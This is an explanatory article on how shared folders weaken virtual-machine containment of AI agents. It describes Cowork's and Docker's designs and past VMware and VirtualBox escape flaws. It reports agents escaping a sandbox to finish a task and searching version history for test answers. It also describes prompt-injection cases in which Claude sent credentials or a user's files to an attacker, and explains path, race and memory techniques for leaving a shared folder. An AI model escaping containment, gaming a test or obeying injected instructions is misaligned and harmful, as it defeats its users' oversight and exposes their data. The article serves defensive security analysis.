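# Shared folders as a weak point in the containment of AI agents

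## How a virtual machine reads and writes files on its host

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. The model proposes a command, the program runs it, and the model reads the output and proposes the next command. Some commands may do damage, so developers often run them inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated by software on a real one. A virtual machine is one kind of agent sandbox, an environment meant to limit what an agent and the code it runs can reach.

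An agent in a virtual machine has little to work on without the user's files, which are on the host computer. The usual solution is a shared folder, a directory on the host that the virtual machine can use as if it were its own. Folder-sharing code has a long record of security flaws. Researchers have reported ways to escape virtual machines through it since at least 2007, and in 2026 they reported ways to escape sandboxes built for agents.

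### Host, guest and hypervisor

The real computer, with its operating system, is the host. The operating system and programs inside the virtual machine are the guest. Between them is the hypervisor. *Guide to Security for Full Virtualization Technologies* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Hoffman, 2011), written for the US standards institute NIST, defines the hypervisor as what controls the flow of instructions between guests and the physical processor, memory and disk. On a desktop computer, a virtual machine is typically an ordinary process belonging to the user who started it. According to Oracle's *Security Guide* for VirtualBox, a desktop hypervisor, the guest has no direct contact with the hardware or with other computers. It has only the emulated devices that the hypervisor supplies, and the virtual machine's settings determine which ones.

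A virtual machine's disk is often a single large file on the host. Inside the guest, the disk appears as a row of numbered blocks, on which the guest builds its own file system. When a program in the guest opens a path, the guest's kernel (the core of an operating system, through which programs reach devices) looks for that path on those blocks. A file at the same path on the host makes no difference, because a request to a virtual disk carries a block number and has no field for a host file's name. A virtual machine without a shared folder therefore has no way to reach host files. Even root access, which gives full administrative control inside the guest, extends only to the guest's own blocks.

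A guest may also reach host files without a shared folder, through a bug in an emulated device or over a network. The *Security* chapter of the documentation for QEMU, a widely used open-source machine emulator, classes the guest as untrusted and the emulated devices as the attack surface, since a bug in one of them could let guest code run inside the QEMU process on the host. Oracle warns that VirtualBox's default network mode leaves the host's loopback interface reachable from the guest. A host program that serves files on that interface may therefore be reachable too. These routes need a bug or an additional service, whereas a shared folder is designed to give the guest access to host files. Scarfone and colleagues were already advising administrators in 2011 to disable file sharing wherever they did not need it.

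For shared folders, "escaping the virtual machine" should mean any way that code in the guest reads, changes or runs something on the host that the user did not give it. QEMU defines escape as guest code gaining control of execution on the host. That is too narrow here because it excludes a guest that obtains the user's private key through a badly written file server without executing anything on the host.

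### One read request, step by step

Suppose that Ana keeps a website project in `/home/ana/site` on a Linux laptop, and shares that folder with a guest, where it appears as `/work`. A program in the guest wants to read `/work/notes/todo.txt`. With virtio-fs, the most recent of the common sharing mechanisms, this happens:

1. The program calls the guest's kernel to open and read the file, exactly as it would for a file on the guest's own disk.
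2. The guest's kernel checks whether this guest user may open the file. Its virtio-fs driver then turns the operation into requests in FUSE, a Linux protocol with a vocabulary of file operations such as look up, open, read and write. The lookup goes one name at a time: `notes` in the top directory, then `todo.txt` in `notes`.
3. The driver places each request in a queue in memory. The queue belongs to a virtual device, which by design looks like a physical device from inside the guest, as OASIS's *Virtual I/O Device (VIRTIO) Version 1.2* (2022), the standard for such devices, puts it.
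4. On the host, a file server takes the request off the queue. A file server here is the host-side program that carries out the guest's requests on a shared folder. For virtio-fs on Linux it is usually a program named virtiofsd.
5. The file server makes a system call of its own, asking the host's kernel for the contents of `/home/ana/site/notes/todo.txt`.
6. The host's kernel checks whether the file server may read that file, and fetches the bytes from the real disk.
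7. The file server puts the bytes into the part of the request's buffer reserved for the reply. The guest's kernel completes the request and passes the bytes to the program.

The Linux kernel documentation's *virtiofs* (2019) describes the guest as the client and the host as the server. A write takes the same route as a read, but the data travels the other way. To speed up access, the host can map a file's contents into a window of memory that the guest reads directly, without a request for each read. The guest still has to set up each mapping through virtiofsd, according to the virtio-fs project.

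In step 2, the guest's kernel checks whether a guest user has permission to access a file. In step 6, the host's kernel checks whether the file server has permission to access the same file. Neither kernel checks whether this guest should have this host file, which is what Ana cares about, so the file server has to check that.

### Whose rights apply

The host kernel treats the request as coming from the file server, so the file server's rights determine whether it succeeds. In VMware's desktop hypervisors, which have their own version of shared folders, the guest can read and write a shared file only if the user running the virtual machine could, according to VMware. Some file servers have more rights than an ordinary user. QEMU's original virtiofsd had to start as root because it needed to create and open files under any user's identity, according to QEMU's manual. The management tool libvirt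 also has an unprivileged mode, in which root inside the guest corresponds to the current user on the host, according to libvirt's *Sharing files with Virtiofs*. This mode reduces the file server's rights, but on a personal laptop most of the files worth stealing belong to the current user.

The QEMU process is meant to have no access to anything the guest lacks, so that a guest gains nothing by taking it over. This is not fully achievable, according to QEMU's documentation. A file server that runs as Ana without further restrictions falls far short of this standard, because it can open her tax returns and saved passwords when it only needs to serve the website's files. *A Shared File System for Virtual Machines*, a 2019 set of slides by Gilbert, Hajnoczi and colleagues, describes a more restricted design for virtiofsd, the virtio-fs file server. It runs as root but confines itself at startup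 to the shared directory and a short list of system calls.

Guest root can bypass the check inside the guest. Hajnoczi writes in *virtiofsd*, a security guide for the program, that guests have root access to the shared directory and that virtiofsd cannot enforce file permissions within it. The guest itself labels each request with a user's identity. Under the VIRTIO standard, the device likewise has no secure way to distinguish one guest user from another, so OASIS leaves enforcement to the driver, which runs in the guest. Anyone who becomes root in the guest can therefore read a file in Ana's folder even if its permissions allow only one guest user to read it.

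Guest root can also replace the driver and send requests that no correct driver would send. FUSE developed on single machines, where the kernel sends requests to a file server that runs as an ordinary user's program. The file server needed no protection from the kernel, which already controlled the whole machine. In virtio-fs, the requests come from the guest's kernel, which is untrusted. Gilbert and colleagues call this a "security inversion". Red Hat therefore tells the makers of virtual devices to validate every request that crosses the boundary, without assuming that the driver follows the specification. Capsem's *Virtualization Security*, the threat model of a sandbox for agents, likewise states that the guest's file client may send malformed requests or try to leave the folder, and that the host's file server must never trust what it receives.

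Gilbert and colleagues note that checking permissions inside the guest was an implementation choice, and OASIS allows a device to translate or restrict the user identities it accepts. These options can limit what guest root may do inside the folder. They do less to confine the guest to the folder, because that depends on how the file server handles paths.

Anyone assessing a sandbox therefore needs to know which limits would still hold if an agent became root in the guest. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, applies this test to the virtual machine in Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work. Two of the virtual machine's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest's kernel and would hold against an agent with root. The guest enforces the other four.

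VMware's manual has long carried the warning "Only enable shared folders if you trust the virtual machine with your data." People run agents in a sandbox because they do not fully trust them, but they still share a folder with the sandbox.

### The families of mechanism

VMware's HGFS (Host-Guest File System) is part of VMware Tools, a package that the user installs in the guest. On a Linux guest, shared folders appear under `/mnt/hgfs`. A kernel driver provides them or, from Linux 4.0 onward, VMware's own FUSE program. The user can make a shared folder read-only in VMware's settings, which lets the guest copy files out of it but not change them.

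VirtualBox shared folders work similarly. Oracle's *Guest Additions* describes a file system driver, installed in the guest, that communicates with the host without using a network. The shares are read-write by default. Anyone who connects to the guest remotely can also access the shared files, because Oracle offers no way to turn off sharing only for remote users.

9p is an older network file protocol from Bell Labs' Plan 9 operating system, which QEMU adapted for sharing files between host and guest. Gilbert and colleagues say that active development of QEMU's version stopped in 2012, and give this as a reason for starting again.

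The virtio-fs project began in 2018. It aimed to make a shared folder behave like a local disk, and nearly as fast, by exploiting the fact that guest and host share a machine. Virtio-fs is a protocol, and the project expects different hypervisors to have different file servers for it, so a flaw in one server may not exist in another.

### Links, races and the confused deputy

In most shared-folder flaws, a file server acts on a different file from the one it approved. Ana's website folder can illustrate the few terms needed to describe how that happens.

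- The export root is the topmost host directory that a file server is willing to serve. Ana's is `/home/ana/site`, so a request for `notes/todo.txt` should mean `/home/ana/site/notes/todo.txt` and never anything above or beside `site`.
- A symbolic link is a file system entry that contains another path, which the operating system follows automatically on opening. If `site/logo.png` is a link to `/home/ana/Pictures/logo.png`, opening the first opens the second.
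- A hard link is a second name for the same stored file. If `site/prices.txt` and `/home/ana/accounts/prices.txt` are hard links to one file, an edit under either name shows up under both.
- A check-then-use race (also TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use") is a flaw in which a program approves a path that then changes before the program uses it. The file server confirms that `site/images` is an ordinary directory, something replaces it with a link to Ana's photo collection, and the file server opens the photo collection.
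- A confused deputy is a program that has authority of its own and gets misled into using it for someone who lacks it. The guest has no right to Ana's tax returns, the file server does, and a badly checked request makes the file server fetch them.

A symbolic link in a shared folder can be harmless or dangerous, depending on whether the guest or the host's file server follows it. Suppose `site/settings` is a link to `/etc/hosts`. When a Linux guest opens it through virtio-fs, the guest's kernel normally receives the text of the link and follows it in the guest's directory tree, which leads to the guest's `/etc/hosts`. If the file server follows the link instead, it reaches the host's `/etc/hosts`, which is outside the shared folder.

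VirtualBox sometimes follows symbolic links on the host by design. According to Oracle, when the software in the guest does not support symbolic links, a link created on the host appears in the guest as if its target were an ordinary file in the shared folder. This is convenient if the host's user made the link. It would be a serious problem if the guest could create links to any file on the host, and by default VirtualBox does not allow guests to create symbolic links. The setting that lifts this restriction is meant for users who trust the guest not to abuse it.

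Symbolic links are especially hard to handle safely when combined with race conditions. QEMU's documentation for a 9p helper program lists a known vulnerability in which following symbolic links in the server could give access to files beyond the export path, and classifies it as a check-then-use flaw. Even without a race, Anthropic points out, a program has to work out where a link leads before it validates the path, or a link inside an authorised folder can lead outside it. Doing this in the right order still leaves a gap between approval and use, during which the guest can rename and replace files and directories in a writable shared folder.

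Hard links, unlike symbolic links, contain no path to inspect. The hard link `site/prices.txt` looks like any other file in the folder, and technically it is one, so by sharing `site`, Ana has also shared that part of her accounts. Ordinary file systems only allow hard links within a single volume, which limits the problem somewhat.

### Why agents get folders, and how an agent can turn on its user

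An agent can run with no access to the user's computer. When Claude executes code in the claude.ai chat service, it does so in a temporary container on remote servers. Anthropic describes the potential damage there as minimal, but says the same of what the agent can accomplish, because it has no lasting workspace and none of the user's files. People want an agent to fix their existing project where it is already stored, and a shared folder allows this with very little effort. Docker's *Architecture* explains that in the company's sandboxes for coding agents, the agent sees the actual host files and changes are instant in both directions.

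Instead of building a boundary, a developer could share the folder and have the user approve each action. Anthropic tried this with Claude Code, its programming agent, and found that users approved about 93% of the requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but the company also observed that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. It has since put most of its engineering effort into containment.

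The boundary has to contain different things depending on how an agent might come to act against the person it works for. Anthropic sorts the risks by whether they start with the user, the model, or an outside attacker.

User misuse can be malicious, but on a personal computer carelessness is probably more relevant. A user might tell the agent to bypass an irritating check, or to run a destructive command that the user doesn't understand. If the agent complies, it can damage the user's own files. A virtual machine helps protect files that are kept outside it, but a writable shared folder lets the agent change or delete the files in that folder.

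Misbehaviour by the model means harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic reports that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task, and have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. The company believes that better models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding unexpected ways around a restriction. These are a developer's brief reports about its own models, so they give little evidence of how often this happens. They do show that an agent may test its boundary with no attacker involved. This used to be an unusual concern, because a traditional guest became dangerous when malicious software got into it.

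Prompt injection is the typical outside attack. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, so an attacker can hide instructions in a web page, document or source file, and the model may follow them. On one benchmark of such attacks, Anthropic reports a success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 of roughly 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. The lower rate is reassuring for any one document, but the higher rate is closer to what an attacker who can keep trying would achieve.

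Misuse and injection can be hard to tell apart. In February 2026 a member of an internal test team at Anthropic persuaded an employee to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the user had entered the instructions, a filter had nothing anomalous to detect, and the company concluded that only limits on the network and the file system could have stopped it.

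A shared folder can also carry malicious instructions into the virtual machine. In a case that outside researchers disclosed to Anthropic, a file in a Cowork user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key for Anthropic's own service. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace, and uploaded them to the attacker's account through a network address that the sandbox permitted. Claude read only files that the user had shared, and the virtual machine's isolation was never broken.

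## The case for mounting the user's folder

A direct mount gives an agent in a virtual machine read and write access to the user's real working folder, and relies on the virtual machine to keep the agent away from everything else. Docker's sandboxes for coding agents use a direct mount by default, and so does Cowork when it runs on the user's own computer. When hidden instructions made Claude act against a Cowork user, the damage was limited to one shared workspace. Supporters of the direct mount accept a risk of about that size.

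### Working on the real files

People often want an agent to change files they already have. In its January 2026 launch announcement for Cowork, Anthropic gives examples such as Claude sorting and renaming files in a downloads folder, or turning a pile of screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses. If Claude sorted a copy of the downloads folder, the original would stay unsorted until someone copied the result back. With a direct mount, the original is sorted when Claude finishes. Anthropic advertises this as access to local files "without manual uploads or downloads".

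Suppose Ana asks an agent to repair the price page of her website. She can keep the page open in a browser and see each repair once the agent saves it. If she corrects a price herself, the agent sees the correction too. By default, Docker also gives the folder the same path in the guest as on the host, so if a failed build prints the path of a faulty file, Ana can find the file at that path on her laptop.

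outrig's *Workspace*, the documentation of a small open-source tool, gives the most explicit argument against staging, in which the agent works on a copy and the user applies the changes afterwards. outrig runs agents in containers, which share the host's kernel, but the argument also applies to virtual machines. Copying a large project takes time at the start of every session, and the copy and the original can then diverge. The user also has to apply the agent's changes before using them, and those changes may conflict with edits made in the meantime. If Ana corrects a price in the original while the agent rewrites the same page in its copy, somebody has to reconcile the two versions. A shared folder holds only one version of the page, although she and the agent can still overwrite each other's work.

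To undo mistakes, outrig recommends Git, a version control program that records earlier states of a project. The user saves the current state before the session, lets the agent work on a separate branch, then compares the two and rolls back any mistakes. According to outrig, a user who wants to review changes before they reach the real files does not yet trust the agent's environment, and should usually tighten that environment instead of adding a staging step. It also acknowledges that if the agent deletes everything in the folder, only Git or a backup can restore it. Git normally keeps its history inside the project folder, so Ana would want a copy elsewhere.

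Inconvenience can also be a security problem. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) argues that every startup delay gives developers a reason to skip the sandbox and run the agent directly on the host. Copying files in and out also takes time, so a supporter of direct mounts can argue that without them, many users would realistically use no sandbox at all.

Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) describes a developer who ran Claude Code on a laptop without a sandbox to move a blog of 146 posts and 6,024 images to new software. The move worked, but the developer had stopped reading individual changes and was judging only the outcome. The post treats a shared workspace as a necessary part of any sandbox for such work, because the agent has to write files that the user can read. To address the remaining risk, it recommends careful review of what the agent wrote.

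### Limiting the damage to one folder

On security, supporters care less about what an agent does inside the virtual machine than about whether the effects stay there. If the agent installs unknown packages, becomes root or wrecks the guest's operating system, the user can delete the virtual machine and start another. Docker writes that "an LLM deciding its own security boundaries is not a security model." Here the user or an administrator decides what to share before the agent runs, so the limit does not depend on the agent's judgement.

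Limiting the agent to one folder would achieve little if the guest also held the passwords to the user's online accounts, so both companies try to keep credentials on the host. In Docker's design, a proxy on the host adds the necessary key to each outgoing request after it leaves the virtual machine, so the guest never holds the key. By default, however, programs in the guest can use the host's SSH agent, which manages login keys, to sign or authenticate.

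### Claude Cowork's design

In its May 2026 account of containment, Anthropic describes the first version of Cowork as a full virtual machine, built on the hypervisors that Apple and Microsoft include in their operating systems. The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel, file system and list of processes. Cowork mounts the workspace folder that the user selects and a settings folder named `.claude`, which are the only parts of the host visible inside the virtual machine. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, the operating system's password store. For each session, the virtual machine receives a token with reduced rights, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own login.

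Anthropic chose this design for office workers. A programmer can often judge whether a shell command is safe to approve, but Anthropic does not expect that of most Cowork users, so it wanted a boundary that does not depend on their approval. It accepts that a compromised Claude could damage the workspace, but it designed the rest of the system so that Claude could reach nothing else unless the user adds connectors to outside services.

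In the first version of Cowork, the agent loop, the program that passes commands and results between the model and the computer, also ran in the guest. No privileged process outside the guest could grant a command an exception. Claude Code has such a process outside its sandbox. It decides for each command whether to apply the sandbox, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get it to run a command unsandboxed.

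Cowork offers three ways to mount a folder:

- Read-only lets the agent consult files without changing them.
- Read-write gives it full use of the folder.
- Read-write without delete lets it create and edit files but not remove them.

The third mode would suit someone who wants Claude to add summaries to a folder of contracts without any risk of the contracts disappearing. Claude could still make a bad edit to an existing contract.

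Anthropic later moved the agent loop from the virtual machine to the host. When everything ran inside the virtual machine, any failure during startup made Cowork unusable. With the loop on the host, Claude can still answer the user and help find the fault. Anthropic judged the effect on security to be minimal because the virtual machine still enforces file and network limits on the code that the agent runs. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, which are add-on programs that give an agent extra tools, to the host. It treats them like any other software the user chooses to install, so the folder limit does not contain them.

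After the move, Claude can reach files in two ways. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, Claude's built-in file tools run on the host, where the application's permission system restricts them to the connected folders. Shell commands and code that Claude writes run in the virtual machine and reach the files through the mount. Administrators who deploy the app with their own model provider can require the file tools to run inside the virtual machine too. Anthropic leaves that setting off by default and says it strengthens isolation but slows file access.

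The change took months to reach everyone. Organisations that had joined during the research preview were still on the older architecture in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*. By October, Anthropic was moving much of Cowork off the user's computer. Felix Rieseberg, who works at Anthropic, explained that users disliked the local virtual machine's effect on disk space, battery and speed, and disliked that work stopped when they closed the laptop (Willison, 2026, *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*). Anthropic says that new tasks on the individual plans have run in the cloud since October 6, but that Team and Enterprise customers can still run local sessions. The mounted folder therefore remains in use.

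### The administrators' folder allowlist

Someone has to choose the folder, and a user in a hurry may choose one that is far too broad. Anthropic therefore lets an organisation's administrators restrict the choice with a setting named `allowedWorkspaceFolders`. Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access* distinguishes three cases:

| Value of the setting | What users can attach |
|---|---|
| Not set | Any folder that their account on the computer can open |
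| A list of folders | Only folders inside the listed ones |
| An empty list | No folders; the agent has only its own scratch space |

The setting is unset by default. Administrators can mark each listed folder read-write or read-only, but the list has no equivalent of the mode that forbids deletion.

The application resolves any links in a path before comparing it with the list of permitted folders. Suppose Ana's employer allows only `~/Documents/Claude`, and that folder contains a symbolic link to her accounts. If Ana tries to attach the link, the application follows it, finds the accounts outside the permitted folder, and refuses. It also resolves `..`, which means "one folder up", before checking a path. In the government edition, the restriction covers the folder picker, requests Claude makes during a session, and Claude's file tools. By default, the app asks the user before giving Claude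 another folder partway through a Cowork session.

Anthropic advises administrators against listing the home folder, because it holds login keys and the scripts that run when a user opens a terminal. Claude can read every listed folder, including those marked read-only. Inside a read-write folder, it can read and write every file the user's account can.

### Docker's mount and its warning

Docker runs each agent in a microVM, a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel. The agent can act as administrator inside the VM, and Docker relies on the hypervisor to contain it. If the user starts an agent without naming a folder, the sandbox mounts the current one. Users who want more separation can choose clone mode, in which the agent edits a private copy of a Git project.

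Docker's *Isolation layers* says of the direct mount, "There is no boundary between the agent's edits and your host filesystem." This applies only to the shared folder, because the virtual machine still separates the agent from the rest of the host. Inside the folder, the agent can create, change or delete anything, including files that the host will later run. Docker advises users to review the changed files before trusting them, as they would a contribution from a stranger.

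The sandbox does not follow symbolic links that lead outside the workspace, but Docker documents hard links as an exception to the folder limit. Access depends only on the path the agent uses, so an agent could read and change part of Ana's accounts through the hard-linked price list in her website folder.

### Standard parts and custom parts

Supporters can also point to the record of the underlying technology. Anthropic reports that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor have been dependable across its products. Seccomp is a Linux feature that restricts which system calls a program may make, and gVisor is a layer that handles a container's system calls so that they do not go straight to the host's kernel. The parts that failed were ones Anthropic had built itself. In the Cowork file theft, its custom network proxy approved the upload because it checked only the destination. In three flaws reported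 in Claude Code, the program acted on a project's contents before the user had agreed to trust the folder.

Anthropic's explanation is that attackers have been testing the standard parts for far longer than anyone has been running agents. It advises other developers to be wary of whatever they build themselves. The evidence comes from one company, whose custom parts were also its newest, so it is hard to tell whether they failed because they were custom or because they were new.

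Docker wrote its own virtual machine monitor, the program that sets up and runs each virtual machine, because Firecracker, the best-known monitor for microVMs, does not run natively on macOS or Windows. Docker's monitor still relies on the hypervisor built into each operating system.

### What the position needs to be true

The case for a direct mount depends on two conditions. The first is that the share is limited to the folder the user chose. That folder must be the export root, and no link inside it can let the guest reach files outside it. Cowork also mounts its settings folder, and Docker mounts a store of agent instructions, read-only by default. These small additional shares must be limited just as strictly.

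The second condition is that the host enforces the limit on which part of a mounted directory the agent may see, since root in the guest could lift a rule in the guest's kernel. The allowlist runs on the host, but it governs which folders a user can attach. Once a folder is attached, the file server has to keep every request from the guest inside it, however the guest forms the request or rearranges the files. *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported an escape from Cowork to a Mac's files, known as SharedRoot, two months after Anthropic set out its design. Anthropic's confidence in standard parts supports the direct mount only if the code that shares the folder is as dependable as the hypervisor.

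## Escapes through VMware and VirtualBox shared folders

VMware and VirtualBox offered shared folders long before anyone ran AI agents in virtual machines, so their long history is evidence of how dependable folder-sharing code is. Researchers have found two kinds of flaw in this code. In a path error, the file server opens a host file outside the shared folder. In a memory error, the sharing code mishandles the memory of the process it runs in, which the guest may be able to exploit without naming a file outside the folder.

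### VMware's check came too early

VMware's file server searched each path for `..` before using it, because a path with enough `..` steps could lead out of the shared folder. In 2007 Greg MacManus of the security firm iDefense found that a guest could get past this check. Code in the guest could then read or write any file on the host that the user running the virtual machine could. AusCERT's *VMware Workstation Shared Folders Directory Traversal Vulnerability* (2007) reproduces the iDefense advisory. The flaw is listed as CVE-2007-1744 in CVE, the public system for identifying software vulnerabilities.

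iDefense confirmed the flaw in VMware Workstation 5.5.3 on a Windows XP host. At least one folder had to be shared. Workstation had the feature switched on by default but shared no folders, so a fresh installation was not exposed. If the shared folder was read-only, the attacker could read files across the host but not write any. Leaving VMware Tools out of the guest did not help, because the vulnerable function was part of the hypervisor. For anyone who could not update, iDefense recommended disabling shared folders.

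VMware fixed the flaw in Workstation 5.5.4 and listed it in *VMSA-2007-0004 Multiple Denial-of-Service issues fixed* (2007). Denial of service means making a system crash or stop responding, so an administrator who read only the title would not have guessed that one of the issues let a guest write to the host's disk.

The fix did not remove the cause. Gerardo Richarte of Core Security, another security firm, was studying the 2007 flaw when he found a second one, CVE-2008-0923. According to Core Security's *Path Traversal Vulnerability in VMware's Shared Folders Implementation* (2008), VMware's code handled each path in this order:

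1. It received the path from the guest as a series of bytes.
2. It searched those bytes for `..`.
3. It converted them to UTF-16, a different way of encoding text.
4. It passed the converted path to the host's file system.

The search in step 2 therefore examined different text from what the host used in step 4. Before 2007, the conversion silently dropped malformed characters, so a path could pass the search and then acquire a `..` on conversion. VMware's fix made the conversion reject malformed text, but the search still ran before the conversion. Core Security's researchers suspected this was not enough, because they thought any filter had to come after the last change to the path. They tested the conversion and found well-formed text that passed the search but contained `..` after conversion.

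The second flaw gave a guest read and write access to any part of the host's file system. VMware's *VMSA-2008-0005* (2008) adds that a program in the guest could create or modify executable files in sensitive locations. This lets a guest get its own code to run on the host, so the flaw meets even QEMU's narrow definition of an escape. It affected three of VMware's desktop products, Workstation, Player and ACE, on Windows hosts. It did not affect VMware's server hypervisors, which had no shared folders, or its products for Linux and Mac hosts.

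Core Security and VMware disagreed about which products had shared folders switched on by default. Core Security wrote that every product with the feature did. VMware said this was true of Workstation 5 and the matching versions of Player and ACE, but that the newer generation had the feature switched off. They agreed that exploitation required at least one shared folder. Core Security still urged people with no shared folders to update, since it could not rule out another way to exploit the same flaw.

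A safe default protected only people who didn't use shared folders. Someone like Ana, who shares a folder so that work can be done in it, would have been exposed whichever account is correct.

Core Security reported the flaw in October 2007. VMware planned a fix for December, then postponed it several times. Core Security published its advisory on 25 February 2008, and VMware released its advisory and the fixes in mid-March. For about three weeks, details of the flaw were public and there was no patch. VMware advised customers to disable shared folders during that period, either globally or for each virtual machine. It had received no reports of the flaw being used against customers.

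In Route Fifty's *VMware vulnerability allows users to escape virtual environment* (2008), Iván Arce, Core Security's chief technology officer, said the flaw mattered because organisations often adopted virtual machines on the assumption that isolating guest from host would improve their security. Developers who put agents in virtual machines rely on the same assumption.

### VirtualBox assumed that folders stay where they are

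Launchpad's *CVE 2012-0111* lists a flaw related to shared folders in VirtualBox 4.1 that could affect the secrecy and integrity of data. The entry gives no cause, so it is unclear whether the flaw was a path error or a memory error.

In a much better documented case, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, found that two cooperating guests could escape a VirtualBox shared folder. Exploit-DB's *Oracle VM VirtualBox* (2017) reproduces the team's explanation.

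A path that goes down through several folders and then up the same number of levels with `..` should end where it started. VirtualBox's check relied on this to work out from the text of the path whether a request would end up outside the shared folder, assuming the folders would not move.

On Linux, however, one program can move a folder while the host's kernel is still following a path through it. The steps up then start from a different place, and the path can end above the export root. The attack required two guests with write access to the same shared folder, one to request a file while the other moved a folder. Together they could access the host's whole file system. Project Zero confirmed this on Linux hosts and made no claim about others.

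This is a check-then-use race. VMware's check failed because the text of the path changed after the server approved it. In VirtualBox, the folders changed while the text stayed the same, so checking the text more carefully would not have caught the problem. In both cases, the server approved a path before the host used it to find the file.

Exploit-DB's copy of Project Zero's report has no CVE number. VulDB's *Oracle VM VirtualBox up to 5.0.33/5.1.15 Shared Folder access control* credits Project Zero with discovering CVE-2017-3538, and its details fit the report. *CVE-2017-3538 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), places the flaw in the shared folder component, lists versions before 5.0.34 and 5.1.16 as affected, and rates the flaw as difficult to exploit.

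Part of the difficulty was presumably that an attacker had to control two guests. Few desktop users would have met that condition in 2017. It is easier to meet now, because a developer may run several agents on one project, each in its own virtual machine, all sharing the same writable folder. Such a developer should not assume that the guests are isolated from one another, since each can rearrange the folders that the others are using.

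### Memory errors in the sharing code

The host's sharing code must interpret a request written by the guest before it opens any file. It stores the request in memory, reads lengths and names from it, and builds a reply. A mistake in any of these steps can let the guest read or alter the host process's memory, even if every path in the request is valid.

A memory error in the guest's half of the sharing code is less serious. *VMware Products Multiple Vulnerabilities*, a bulletin from Hong Kong's computer emergency response team (HKCERT), includes a flaw in `HGFS.sys`, a driver for VMware's shared folders, that could let an attacker run code on the guest system. This would give the attacker more power inside the virtual machine without letting them escape it.

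VMware disclosed a memory error in the host's half of the shared-folder code in May 2008, about two months after it fixed the second path error. *VMSA-2008-0008* (2008) describes CVE-2008-2098 as a heap buffer overflow, in which code writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. If at least one folder was shared, a guest program without administrative rights might have used the error to run code in vmx, the host process that runs the virtual machine. VMware added that heap protection in the host operating system might prevent exploitation.

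Of the two flaws of 2008, the path error affected only Windows hosts, because it came from a text conversion in Windows, but it was present in both the older and the newer generation of products. The overflow affected Windows, Linux and Mac hosts, but only in the newer generation.

VirtualBox had a similar sequence in 2017. Version 5.1.18 included the fix for the moving-folder flaw, but Project Zero found a double free in its shared folder feature, according to Exploit-DB. A double free occurs when a program releases the same block of memory twice, which can corrupt whatever the program stores there next. An ordinary program in a Windows guest could trigger the flaw and corrupt memory in the VirtualBox process on the Windows host. OSV's *CVE-2017-3587* (2017) rates the flaw's severity at 8.4 out of 10 on the CVSS scale and lists versions before 5.0.38 and 5.1.20 as affected.

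### Why leaked memory is useful to an attacker

The two most recent flaws here are information leaks in HGFS, VMware's shared-folder system. They let a guest read some of the host process's memory but not change it.

Gwangun Jung and Junoh Lee of the security firm Theori discovered CVE-2024-22270, which VMware (2024) lists among the flaws that researchers demonstrated in March 2024 at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest. According to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) VMware Workstation hgfsVMCI_fileread Use of Uninitialized Variable Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2024), the code used memory that it had not properly initialized. Such memory can still hold data from its previous use. An attacker who already had high privileges in the guest could exploit the flaw to read sensitive information, which GCVE (2024) describes as privileged information from the hypervisor's memory.

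The memory the attacker reads might contain data that the host process was handling, or only meaningless bytes. A memory address may be the most useful content for someone trying to take over the host.

Operating systems place the parts of a program at unpredictable addresses each time it starts, a defence known as address space layout randomisation. An attacker with another flaw that can overwrite memory in the hypervisor's process would therefore have to guess where to write, and a wrong guess would probably just crash the virtual machine. A leaked address removes much of the guesswork. Zero Day Initiative warns that an attacker could combine the leak with other vulnerabilities to run code in the hypervisor.

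The severity scores do not fully reflect how much more valuable these leaks are to an attacker who already has a second flaw. VMware scored each leak 7.1. For the later one, CVE-2025-22226, the score counts a serious loss of confidentiality and no effect on integrity or availability, which is accurate for the leak on its own.

CVE-2025-22226 is an out-of-bounds read, in which code reads past the end of the memory it should read. According to VMware's *VMSA-2025-0004* (2025), someone with administrative privileges in the guest may be able to use it to leak memory from the vmx process. It affected the desktop products Workstation and Fusion and the server hypervisor ESXi. Microsoft's threat intelligence team reported it along with two other flaws, and VMware had information suggesting that attackers had already used all three. The US government added CVE-2025-22226 to its catalogue of known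 exploited vulnerabilities on the day VMware published its advisory (GCVE, 2025).

*The Great VM Escape*, by the security company Huntress, describes an intrusion that the company stopped in December 2025, in which attackers deployed tools for escaping from ESXi virtual machines. Huntress concluded, with moderate confidence, that the tools used the HGFS leak to locate the vmx process in memory and the other two flaws for the rest of the escape. It also found signs that the tools existed more than a year before VMware's advisory. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, judged that the attackers in a separate intrusion, which began in February 2026, had probably used the same three flaws.

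Both accounts describe human intruders attacking organisations' servers, and neither involves an AI agent. They are still the strongest evidence in the VMware and VirtualBox record that attackers consider flaws in file-sharing code worth exploiting. For the path errors of 2007, 2008 and 2017, the published evidence consists of researchers' demonstrations.

### Which flaws remain when sharing is off

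| Flaw | Product | Kind | Was a shared folder needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2007-1744 | VMware | Path error | Yes |
| CVE-2008-0923 | VMware | Path error | Yes |
| CVE-2008-2098 | VMware | Memory error | Yes |
| CVE-2017-3538 | VirtualBox | Path error | Yes, writable by two guests |
| CVE-2017-3587 | VirtualBox | Memory error | Yes, as Project Zero reported it |
| CVE-2024-22270 | VMware | Memory error | Not stated |
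| CVE-2025-22226 | VMware | Memory error | Apparently not |

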